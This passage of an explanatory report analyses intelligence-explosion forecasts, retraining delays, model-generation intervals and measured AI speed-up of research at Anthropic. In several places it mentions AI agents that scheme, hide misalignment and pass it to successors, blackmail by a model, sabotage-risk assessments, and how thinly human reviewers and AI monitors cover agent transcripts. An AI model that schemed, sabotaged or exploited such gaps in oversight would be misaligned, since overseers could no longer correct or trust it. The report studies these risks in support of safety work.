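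With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because AI might also speed up chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less for this period than for predicting when automated coding would arrive. The model's least certain input is how quickly research taste improves, which the project estimated from how fast AI had passed through the human range of skill on other tasks.

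The project also corrected its earlier forecast of when superhuman coding would arrive, which had ignored diminishing returns. With median inputs, the new model's date is three to five years later.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added other ways to predict automated coding, because METR's time horizon, which it had relied on, leaves too much uncertain. Kokotajlo prefers to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers write code with AI. He estimated it at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and set the threshold for automated coding at 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Predictions from revenue and from the time horizon gave similar dates. The project also judged that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace described in AI 2027.

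The same update lowered the chance of very fast progress after automated coding, because the model now allows for the time training runs take. In a quarter of his simulations, Brendan Halstead, its third forecaster, also added a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, to allow for steps that have to happen in order. He thought unreliable or misaligned AI might also hold back automated coding, in which case faster alignment research would speed up capabilities too.

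The December 2025 model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a deliberately small alternative with 8. METR's main criticism of the larger model was that changing a single parameter, which governs whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move its forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

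### What forecasters expected

All of these forecasts come from people who had already thought hard about an intelligence explosion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, included some people who had not. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events in general. The survey asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

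The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' only to 20.5%. The experts put the chance of threefold acceleration above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even then. Both groups expected rapid gains from improvements made after the main training run, and thought the supply of chips was unlikely to accelerate sharply.

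Eighteen people are too few to represent a field, and on several questions their answers differed by factors of thousands. METR calls the results suggestive at most. The results mainly show that people can accept the feedback loop in principle and still think it unlikely to run fast within a few years.

### How short the loop can get

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if each improvement helped researchers as soon as they found it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, drops this assumption. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. It can be very short for some improvements, such as better software tools for an existing model, but it takes months for others, such as a better method of pretraining, because a company has to train a new model first.

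Ord proves that when software improves in separate steps, it can become infinitely good, as the equation predicts, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Large improvements at each step cannot make up for steps that stay the same length.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software becomes twice as good on every trip, and that the first trip takes six months and each later trip takes half as long as the one before. Software would then improve without limit within a year. If no trip can take less than a month, the first four trips take eleven and a half months and make software 16 times as good. After that, it doubles every month, which is six times as fast as at the start, and the pace stops increasing.

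Ord expects something like this in practice, with progress accelerating while automation shortens the loop, then running at a high but constant rate once the loop reaches its minimum length, and finally levelling off as software nears its limits. He gives no figures for the minimum, so his paper offers no speed-up to compare with the others. He warns that a steady tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

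His analysis also makes forecasts harder to test, because whether growth would become explosive depends on returns at every stage. A few months of accelerating progress could therefore neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

Adding more researchers may not shorten the loop much either. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers, if expert-level AI needs as much computing power as today's systems. A July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page argues that limits on working in parallel could still delay runaway growth. Economists have tested the growth equation only on industries whose research grew by a few percent a year, so nobody knows how it behaves when the workforce grows a thousandfold.

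Erdil and Barnett (2025), whose views are discussed by Forethought and by Kokotajlo and Lifland, expect a much smaller effect. They think r is probably near or below 1 once experiments and data are taken into account, and that it would soon fall below 1 even if it started higher. Software would then improve less than tenfold before the explosion faded, or less than a year's progress at the recent rate. They also argue that AI research needs so many different skills that AI might automate it only after most other work.

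Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies have strong reasons to automate their own research first. Later evidence supports this, as AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026. They also argue that new abilities raise r by more than the factor of two that Davidson allows, but they have no measurement of how much more. Erdil and Barnett's lower figure for r is well within Forethought's range.

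### Why the forecasts differ

| Forecast | Starting point | Result | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Full automation, fixed chips | About 60% chance that three or more years of progress fit into one, and 20% for ten or more | Initial speed-up and distance to the limits of software |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation, no initial jump, no compute limit | Software progress ten times as fast after 17 months | λ of 1.40 |
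| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder in March 2027, fixed training compute | Superintelligence about a year later (median) | Time people alone would need for each step |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coding, growing chip supply | With Lifland's inputs, 26% chance of superintelligence within a year and 43% within three | How fast research taste improves |
| METR survey | The world in August 2025 | Threefold speed-up over two years before 2029: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Eighteen people's judgement |
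| Erdil and Barnett | Automated research, fixed chips | Less than a tenfold improvement in software | r near or below 1 |
| Ord | Any feedback loop made of separate steps | Acceleration ends when the loop reaches its minimum length | Unknown minimum length |

Much of the spread comes from forecasters answering different questions. Forethought estimates what would happen after full automation, while METR's panel estimated what would happen by a fixed date, whether or not full automation came in time. The two estimates are compatible, since someone who accepts Forethought's 60% and sees a one-in-three chance of full automation early enough would give METR an answer of 20%, the panel's median.

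Some of the remaining difference comes from the units used. Kokotajlo and Lifland's speed-up of 25 and Chan and colleagues' speed-up of 10 apply only to software progress. If the number of chips stays fixed, and assuming chips accounted for half of past progress, the overall speed-ups are about 12 and 5. Forethought's median initial speed-up of 8 becomes 4.

The models disagree mainly about how much a very large amount of AI labour can do with a limited number of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland's starting speed is higher than Forethought's partly because they assume copies of the best researcher, while Forethought assumes copies of the existing staff. Their guesses about the later steps also imply an r of about 4, more than three times Forethought's median. With Erdil and Barnett's lower r, the whole effect is at most a year's progress. The historical data on r don't show which estimate is right,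 because they all come from years when the number of chips was growing fast.

The forecasts share more evidence than the table suggests. Forethought based its initial speed-up on a survey of five researchers, which was also one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's sources for their figure of 25. Forethought also drew on a poll about compute that Kokotajlo and Lifland had used, and Davidson worked on both the Forethought paper and the paper by Chan and colleagues. The forecasts' agreement that progress could go several times faster therefore rests partly on the same few people's guesses.

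## Can a new model arrive sooner than its training run allows?

The training run is most likely to set the minimum length of Ord's feedback loop. In early 2025, a frontier run took about three months, and a new frontier model came out every one to two years. If AI cut the rest of the cycle to nothing and runs stayed the same length, new models could come out at most four to eight times as often. In *State of play of AI progress*, from his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert raises this objection to AI 2027, arguing that the forecast's speed-ups have to include the time it takes to train the AIs.

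In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Tom Davidson concludes that retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. He estimates the delay twice, once with a short theoretical argument and once with a pair of spreadsheets, and the two estimates are far apart.

### Stronger models or shorter runs

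The theoretical argument depends on the fact that companies can choose how long a run lasts. With a fixed stock of chips, the strength of a new model depends on two things:

effective compute ∝ run length × algorithmic efficiency

If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a model with twice the effective compute in the same time, or an equally strong model in half the time.

Suppose a company trained its last model in 100 days and its algorithms have since become ten times as efficient. It can split the gain between a shorter training run and more effective compute in any way, as long as the two factors multiply to ten. The table gives four options. The last column assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, as it has recently.

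| Length of the new run | Effective compute, relative to the old model | Equivalent progress at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10 times | 12 months |
| 68 days | 6.8 times | 10 months |
| 32 days | 3.2 times | 6 months |
| 10 days | the same | none |

With the 32-day option, the company gives up half a year of progress in this model but can start on the next one 68 days sooner.

Davidson then asks how a company would have to divide its gains for progress to keep accelerating. He estimates that, leaving retraining aside, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. He treats a cycle as two steps, improving the software and then training a model with it, and both have to take half as long for the whole cycle to go twice as fast. The first five doublings make the AI researchers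 good enough to halve the time the first step takes. A sixth doubling halves the training run but doesn't make the model any stronger. In the formula, effective compute has to rise 32-fold (2^5) while the run halves, so efficiency has to rise 64-fold (2^6). The 68-day option in the table uses this five-to-one split.

Progress therefore still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace needs about 20% more software improvement than it would if models didn't have to be retrained. With each doubling, training runs halve in length, from 100 days to 50 to 25.

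The extra doubling matters most when progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. If one doubling of software doubled the pace, retraining would mean that two were needed, and the company would use half of its gains to shorten training runs. Forethought's later median forecast implies that the pace doubles only after about 20 doublings of software, so a 21st makes little difference. By this argument, retraining mainly rules out the most extreme explosions.

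Davidson's argument simplifies by treating algorithm improvement and training as strictly consecutive. Researchers keep improving algorithms during a run, so the real delay could be smaller. He also assumes that training can spread across enough chips at once, and he warns that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if it can't. Each step of a training run starts from the result of the one before, so the steps can't run at the same time. If better algorithms reduce the calculation in each step, each chip has less to do, and past some point the chips spend most of their time exchanging data.

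Scale-dependent algorithms, which Davidson wrote about in 2026, also make training runs harder to shorten. On a fixed stock of chips, a shorter run uses less computation, so algorithms that help only in large runs lose some of their advantage. A company whose new algorithms are ten times as efficient as its old ones in a 100-day run might therefore need rather more than 10 days to match its old model.

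### Would companies shorten their runs?

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes this trend will continue until runs last a year, which it expects around March 2029 (90% interval: February 2028 to November 2030). Epoch AI adds that runs may stop getting longer well before they reach a year, and that competition between products may push companies towards shorter runs.

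Longer runs now are compatible with shorter ones later, because the best length depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a company wants the strongest possible model by a certain date, has a fixed stock of chips, and can't change its algorithms once a run has begun. An early start gives it more computing time, and a late start gives it better algorithms. If efficiency doubles every T days, a run of L days produces a model whose strength is proportional to

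L × 2^(−L/T)

This is largest when L = T ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. If software doubles every 4.5 months, the rate Chan and colleagues use for the present, the best run lasts about six and a half months, so a company with a 100-day run has no reason to shorten it. A 100-day run becomes too long once software improves about twice as fast.

If software doubled every month, the best run length would be about 43 days, and the resulting model would be 1.6 times as strong as one from a 100-day run ending on the same date. Even a 10-day run would produce a model within 20% of the strength of the 100-day one. The best length halves whenever the doubling time halves, as Davidson assumes.

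An older Epoch analysis, *The longest training run*, covers the more realistic case where hardware also improves. The best run then lasts less than three months if the company can't upgrade its hardware during the run, and less than 1.2 years if it can. These are probably overestimates, partly because the analysis uses a cautious estimate of software progress and partly because uncertainty leads developers to choose shorter runs.

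Overlapping runs also let new models arrive more often than one run's length would allow. A company could divide its chips among three 100-day runs, start them about 33 days apart, and finish a new model every 33 days. If it instead put all its chips into one 33-day run after another, it would finish models just as often, with the same computation per model and algorithms 67 days more recent. If software efficiency doubles every month, those algorithms would be nearly five times as efficient. Overlapping runs therefore make sense mainly when a company can't train on all its chips at once. They give alignment researchers new models to study more often, but each improvement to pretraining still takes 100 days to reach a finished model.

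### What the spreadsheets add

In the spreadsheets, automation arrives suddenly. A company has just finished a 100-day training run of 10^29 operations for the first AI that can do all AI research, and now uses the same chips to improve it. Software progress starts at about ten times its early 2025 rate.

In the first spreadsheet, all the chips do research, and each new algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the second, half the chips do research and the other half keep training the AI. Its productivity rises in proportion to the total effective compute it has received, including the original 10^29.

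This starting total is so large that progress is slow at first. After 60 days, better algorithms have made each unit of computation four times as effective as it was at the start, but the total has risen only from 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^29, because 60 days on half the chips add little to 100 days on all of them. The total reaches 2.5 times its starting value after 100 days and 13 times after 200. Growth speeds up because a better AI finds new algorithms faster, and these make further training more effective. Elsewhere in the note, Davidson gives higher figures for the same dates (more than 3 times, and 100 times), so the path is only a rough guide.

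The next table shows how long software takes to become infinitely good in the equations. Davidson uses that point as a stand-in for reaching the real limit, whatever it is. Each column uses a different assumption about how fast progress accelerates.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | 4.3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling time, with research labour held fixed (months) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
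| Duration without retraining (months) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Duration with retraining, first run 100 days (months) | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Duration with retraining, first run 30 days (months) | 16 | 10 | – | 3.2 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion about three times as long. Davidson concludes that it would then last more than 10 months unless the assumptions are very extreme, as in the last column, where software also starts out improving twice as fast. If the first run takes 30 days, retraining makes the explosion about twice as long, and the 10-month minimum falls to 7 months.

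Much of this delay comes from splitting the chips between research and training, not from waiting for training. Halving research compute would by itself double every duration in the no-retraining row, to 16, 10, 6 and 2.6 months, which is almost the same as the 30-day results. With a 100-day run, the large starting total adds roughly another two-thirds. A company could lose less research by giving training a much smaller share of its chips, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2024, but its AI researchers would then benefit more slowly from each new algorithm.

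The second spreadsheet is lenient, though, in assuming that the AI keeps everything it has already learned while each new algorithm improves the next day's training. Some improvements, such as a new network design, usually require a company to start again with an untrained network, which loses the benefit of all the earlier computation. Ege Erdil, who is sceptical about a software intelligence explosion, built a version in which each model has to start from scratch.

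### Why the two estimates disagree

The delay from retraining is about 20% in the theoretical argument and 100% to 250% in the spreadsheets. Davidson attributes the difference to how long training runs are at full automation. In the theoretical argument, companies have already been shortening their runs as progress sped up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about 10 days by the time software improves ten times as fast. The spreadsheets start at the same tenfold speed with runs of 100 or 30 days, and even 30 days is three times as long as the theory implies.

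The size of the delay therefore depends on how abruptly automation arrives. If AI goes from helping researchers to replacing them within a few months, companies will still have the long training runs they planned when they expected slower progress, and the spreadsheets will be the better guide. If automation is gradual, companies will have time to adapt.

Automation has been gradual so far, which favours the theoretical argument. But 20% is close to a best case, because it requires companies to shorten their runs exactly as progress speeds up and training to spread across chips without loss. The delay could also be more than threefold if companies train each model from scratch. The difference between a 20% delay and a threefold one is large enough to change what an alignment team could do. In the column with three doublings, for example, a 20% delay would turn five months into six, while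 the spreadsheet's delay turns them into 16.

### Improving a model without retraining it

Davidson thinks the first spreadsheet, in which improvements take effect immediately, fairly represents some kinds of progress. He lists better prompting, better use of tools, more efficient ways of running a model, and programs such as Auto-GPT, an early attempt to turn a chat model into an agent by having it prompt itself repeatedly. He also includes fine-tuning, with less confidence. If these produced large gains, an explosion could be much faster than in the second spreadsheet.

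Prompts, tools and scaffolds are the quickest parts of an AI system to change. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and divide a long job into steps. An engineer or an AI agent can rewrite and test one in a day. The neural network itself does not change, so a scaffold can bring out and combine abilities the model learned in training but adds few new ones. A model can also learn from documents in its prompt, though researchers disagree about whether it can master a large body of unfamiliar ideas that way.

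Efficiency gains let the same chips run more copies of a model, or run them faster. Quantisation, a common technique, stores the numbers in a network with less precision. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 reduces memory use for those numbers to a quarter. Quantisation can reduce it by at most a factor of 16, at one bit per number, and models usually start making more mistakes well before that. More or faster copies do more research, but their ideas are no better than the original model's.

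Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. It still needs a training run, but a far smaller one, and it gives a company a cheaper AI researcher with much of the larger model's skill. The larger model's ability roughly limits the smaller one's, so distillation can spread a capability more easily than it can raise the frontier. The smaller model can also pick up the larger one's faults, which adds to AISI's concern about flaws passing from one model to the next.

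Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the network and can add new skills. In a comment on the returns to software research, Davidson gives o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as his example of what such methods can achieve. But in reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of words before it receives a single score, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every word it predicts. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of computing from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. Large gains from reinforcement learning can therefore require a long run of their own, which brings back the delay that a company hoped to avoid. Fine-tuning on new material can also make a network worse at things it could do before.

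Davidson estimated in the same comment that improvements made after pretraining together multiply r, the returns to software research, by about 1.45. If that is right, a little under a third of software progress comes from such improvements (0.45 ÷ 1.45). He also suspected that their returns diminish steeply while the base model stays the same. If so, a company that stopped pretraining could expect quick gains for a while, then much slower ones until it had a new base model.

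### What counts as a new generation

With these methods, the version people use can change more often than the base model. A company might train a new base model every few months and improve its tools, fine-tuning and scaffolds every week in between. The training run still limits how often a new base model arrives, but if a generation means any system noticeably more capable than the last, several could come from a single run.

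Alignment researchers benefit when several versions share one base model. If the base model stays in use for months, they have time to try many fixes by fine-tuning, as Kutasov and colleagues did for blackmail, and what they learn about the base model probably applies to later versions.

Safety tests go out of date faster when the version in use keeps changing. A new scaffold can let a model act for longer without supervision, or reach tools it lacked during testing, even though the network is identical. The safety team may then be relying on tests of a system that is no longer in use.

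With continuous retraining, as in Davidson's second spreadsheet, researchers would not even have a stable base model. They could still save a copy of the network on a given day and study that, but by day 200 the AI in use would have 13 times the effective compute of the copy saved on day 0. There would also be no release date in between at which the company would naturally stop to test the AI.

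## How many model generations would be left, and how long would each last?

A company that automates its research can use the extra speed to replace its models more often or to take bigger steps between them. The number of generations that alignment researchers get before AI becomes dangerous depends on this choice, and on how far away the danger is. A rough count needs only three quantities. P is the progress still needed to reach a dangerous level, in years at today's pace. The progress speed-up is s, and the generation interval is τ (tau). If s and τ stay constant, then

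calendar time left = P ÷ s

generations left = P ÷ (s × τ)

Each model generation advances by s × τ years of progress at today's pace, so the number of generations is the distance divided by s × τ. A company that moves ten times as fast and replaces its models ten times as often advances by the same amount per generation as before.

### Three years of progress at ten times the speed

Suppose a dangerous level of capability is three years away at today's pace, and a new model generation arrives every four months. Nine generations would then remain. Both numbers are illustrative, though four months is close to Anthropic's recent record. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and three stronger models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview) by April 2026, not counting the smaller update Opus 4.1.

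If progress goes ten times as fast, the three years shrink to about 3.6 months. The table shows how many generations fit into that time. The last column assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year at today's pace.

| Generation interval | Generations left | Progress in each step, at today's pace | Rise in effective compute per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.9 | 40 months | about 2,000 times |
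| 1 month | 3.6 | 10 months | 6.8 times |
| 12 days | 9 | 4 months | 2.2 times |

If the interval between models stays at four months, the next model contains 40 months of progress and is past the dangerous level, so the current model is the last one researchers can study while mistakes still do little harm. With a one-month interval, three more models come out below that level and the fourth passes it. With a 12-day interval, researchers get the same nine steps as at today's pace, but in 110 days instead of three years.

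Smaller speed-ups also remove generations.

| Speed-up | Calendar time left | Generations left if the interval stays at 4 months | Interval that would keep all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 9 | 4 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 4.5 | 2 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 3 | 40 days |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 0.9 | 12 days |

METR estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks at twice its earlier rate. Forethought gives about a 60% chance of a threefold or greater speed-up after full automation.

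Training runs as long as those of early 2025 fit into a four-month interval but not a two-month one. Even at the milder speed-up, which doubles the speed, a company would have to shorten its runs or overlap them to keep all nine generations.

The count also depends on which models qualify as a generation. If only new frontier models trained from scratch qualify, and they still come out every one to two years, then three years of progress at today's pace would include one to three of them. If progress were twice as fast but the interval between models stayed the same, those three years of progress would take a year and a half and include one at most.

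### When progress accelerates

Most forecasts have progress speeding up as it goes, so s changes from month to month, and τ may change too. The count then needs two integrals:

P = ∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt

N = ∫₀ᵀ dt ÷ τ(t)

The first adds up daily progress until it reaches P, which gives T, the calendar time left. The second adds up the fraction of a generation that passes each day, which gives N, the number of generations.

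If the interval shrinks by the same factor that progress speeds up, τ(t) equals τ₀ ÷ s(t), where τ₀ is today's interval. The second integral is then the first divided by τ₀, so N = P ÷ τ₀. In the example this gives nine again, whatever path the speed-up takes. Davidson's theoretical argument about retraining, in which training runs halve in length whenever the pace of software progress doubles, is close to this case.

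If the interval between generations shrinks by less than the speed-up, fewer generations are left. If it shrinks only with the square root of the speed-up, the nine generations become about six at a speed-up of 2, five at 3, and three at 10.

If the interval between generations doesn't shrink, the steps also become unequal. Suppose that three years of progress fit into one year, that the year contains three generations of four months each, and that progress is twice as fast in each generation as in the one before. The three steps then contain about 5, 10 and 21 months of progress. The last step, which reaches the dangerous level, contains more than half of the total.

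Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI 2027 forecast is an extreme case. Their median dates put all three steps from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence within 13 months. If each model generation lasted four months, researchers would get about one model per step.

### Bigger steps make the last model a poorer guide

Alignment researchers use what they learn from one model to prepare for the next, and this works less well the further apart the two models are. If progress were ten times faster than today, a four-month generation would contain as much progress as 40 months does now, roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. GPT-2 mostly continued whatever text it received and had no rules to follow, so researchers could not have used it to study how people persuade a chatbot to break its rules.

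Companies already rely on small steps between models when they argue that a new model is safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and that this assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Such an argument saves a company from doing a new assessment for every model. It is reasonable when the next model is slightly stronger, but would be hard to defend for a model with 2,000 times the effective compute of its predecessor.

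Plans to automate alignment research also depend on small steps between generations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with people on the alignment research for the next, and people hand over a larger share of the work each time. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. The plan requires that the first agent isn't scheming and that the gap between generations stays small enough for each agent to do the research its successor needs.

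Taking many small steps has a drawback, because each one is another chance to approve a bad model. If each assessment independently had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such error over nine generations would be about 17%. Nine small steps would then be safer than one large step only if the assessment of the large step would fail more than 17% of the time. That seems likely for a step as large as the one from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, but nobody has measured either error rate.

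A company could fill a large gap between generations by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, or by training and testing smaller models of intermediate strength. But a checkpoint from pretraining hasn't been through the post-training that shapes the finished model's behaviour, and no outside users would have tried it. Ord worries in particular about losing that outside use, and argues that larger jumps between releases would leave society no opportunity to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI.

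Companies could also fix the size of each step in capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Faster research would bring a company to the next limit sooner without making the step larger.

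### What a 12-day generation would lose

Nine 12-day generations would be less useful to alignment researchers than nine four-month generations, even though the steps between generations are the same size. Some kinds of evidence accumulate with calendar time, and a model in use for only 12 days produces much less of that evidence.

Rare failures are the simplest example. If a model completes n tasks without a certain failure, the failure rate is below about 3 in n, with 95% confidence. At 10,000 long tasks a day, four months without a failure would put the rate below 1 in 400,000, but 12 days would only put it below 1 in 40,000. Running more copies of the model would make up for the missing tasks, but it wouldn't reveal problems that take weeks to appear, such as a hidden fault in software that nobody uses until the following month.

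Outside testing would suffer more, because it already takes longer than 12 days. Anthropic finished a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review 29 days later, on 12 March. At ten times today's speed, 29 days would bring more than nine months of progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR's assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data. Six 12-day generations would fit into those 11 weeks.

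Outside reviews can already come too late for the model they concern. On 8 May, METR (2026) published another review, this time of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. By then, Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview. AI could help reviewers work faster, but they would still have to negotiate access, interview staff and agree on what they may publish.

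People inside the company would also have less time to understand results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what companies have disclosed about human review of their AI agents. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. At that rate they would read about 870 transcripts during a four-month generation and fewer than 90 during a 12-day one. They almost always read these within a week of the agent producing them, so in a 12-day generation they might not read transcripts from the second week until after the successor had taken over.

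Companies can respond to an emergency much faster than this. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Someone stopped the run after two and a half hours, well within even a 12-day generation. Finding out why an agent misbehaved and whether new training fixes the problem takes far longer. Anthropic took about six months to largely fix the blackmail problem, enough time for fifteen 12-day generations.

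AI could do more of the reading, and in some fields that works well. To solve Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem in mathematics, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents wrote. Nobody had to, because a computer could check the proof. Computers can't check most evidence about a model's intentions the same way. AI monitors can help sift it, but they may share the blind spots of the agents they watch.

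In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment in which, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. If each model had to wait 14 days before it could help build the next, a 12-day interval would become 26 days, while a four-month generation would lengthen by at most 12%. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts to improve itself without human help. Six waits would total at most 84 days, and each is about half as long as METR's 29-day review.

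### How far away is the dangerous level?

The number of generations is proportional to P, and P is the least certain of the three quantities. The table keeps the interval at four months and varies the distance.

| Distance to the dangerous level (P) | Today's pace | Speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 3 | Speed-up of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 year | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
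| 3 years | 9 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 10 years | 30 | 15 | 10 | 3 |

If the interval shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, the first column of results applies at every speed.

Much of the uncertainty comes from people meaning different things by "dangerous". Pistillo and colleagues argue that companies could begin to lose control of AI agents today, without any intelligence explosion. They worry about agents that do a company's research, hide their misalignment and pass it on to their successors. For that danger, P may be close to zero. Someone who worries only about superintelligence could put P far higher, for example at the 118 years of unaided human research implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates. Both figures could be right, since they refer to different dangers.

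The answer also depends on what "today's pace" means, because that pace has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability and found that three had sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On those three measures, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. If the danger was forecast to be three years away at the older pace, it would be 12 to 18 months away at the newer one. With four-month generations, that leaves three to four and a half generations instead of nine. The new baseline already includes this acceleration, so including it in s would count it twice.

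That acceleration may also not apply to the abilities that make a model dangerous. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. If danger depends more on skills like long-term planning or deceiving people, P could shrink more slowly than the main benchmarks suggest.

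The capabilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November. A company that can't measure how capable its models are can't know how far they are from a dangerous level, even if everyone agrees on what that level is.

By contrast, companies know the interval and could publish it. Ord suggests that governments could require them to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. The three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* cover how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power, but not the interval. Outsiders have to infer it from release dates, which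 leave out models that a company uses only internally.

An average value of P can be misleading when the range is this wide. Suppose a team thinks distances of six months, three years and ten years are equally likely, and expects a speed-up of 3 with four-month generations. It would have half a generation, three generations or ten generations left, for an average of 4.5. If it planned its research around four or five more models, there would be a one-in-three chance that the next model was already past the dangerous level.

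## Has AI already sped up AI research?

AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic did not let it publish most of the evidence behind these conclusions. It is less clear whether AI has sped up research elsewhere. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, and AI agents still do poor research when they work without people.

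### What METR saw at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR relied only on records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

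The estimate that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani reported that this amounts to as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

These scores include models that Anthropic has used but never released. METR placed them on the same timeline as the public models by dating each to the day most employees first had access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but grants that the public models alone would support another reading, in which progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. A one-off jump would bring the dangerous level closer without making later progress faster.

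The trend on METR's chart may have both jumped and steepened. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. With so few models on the chart, it is hard to tell a jump from a change of slope.

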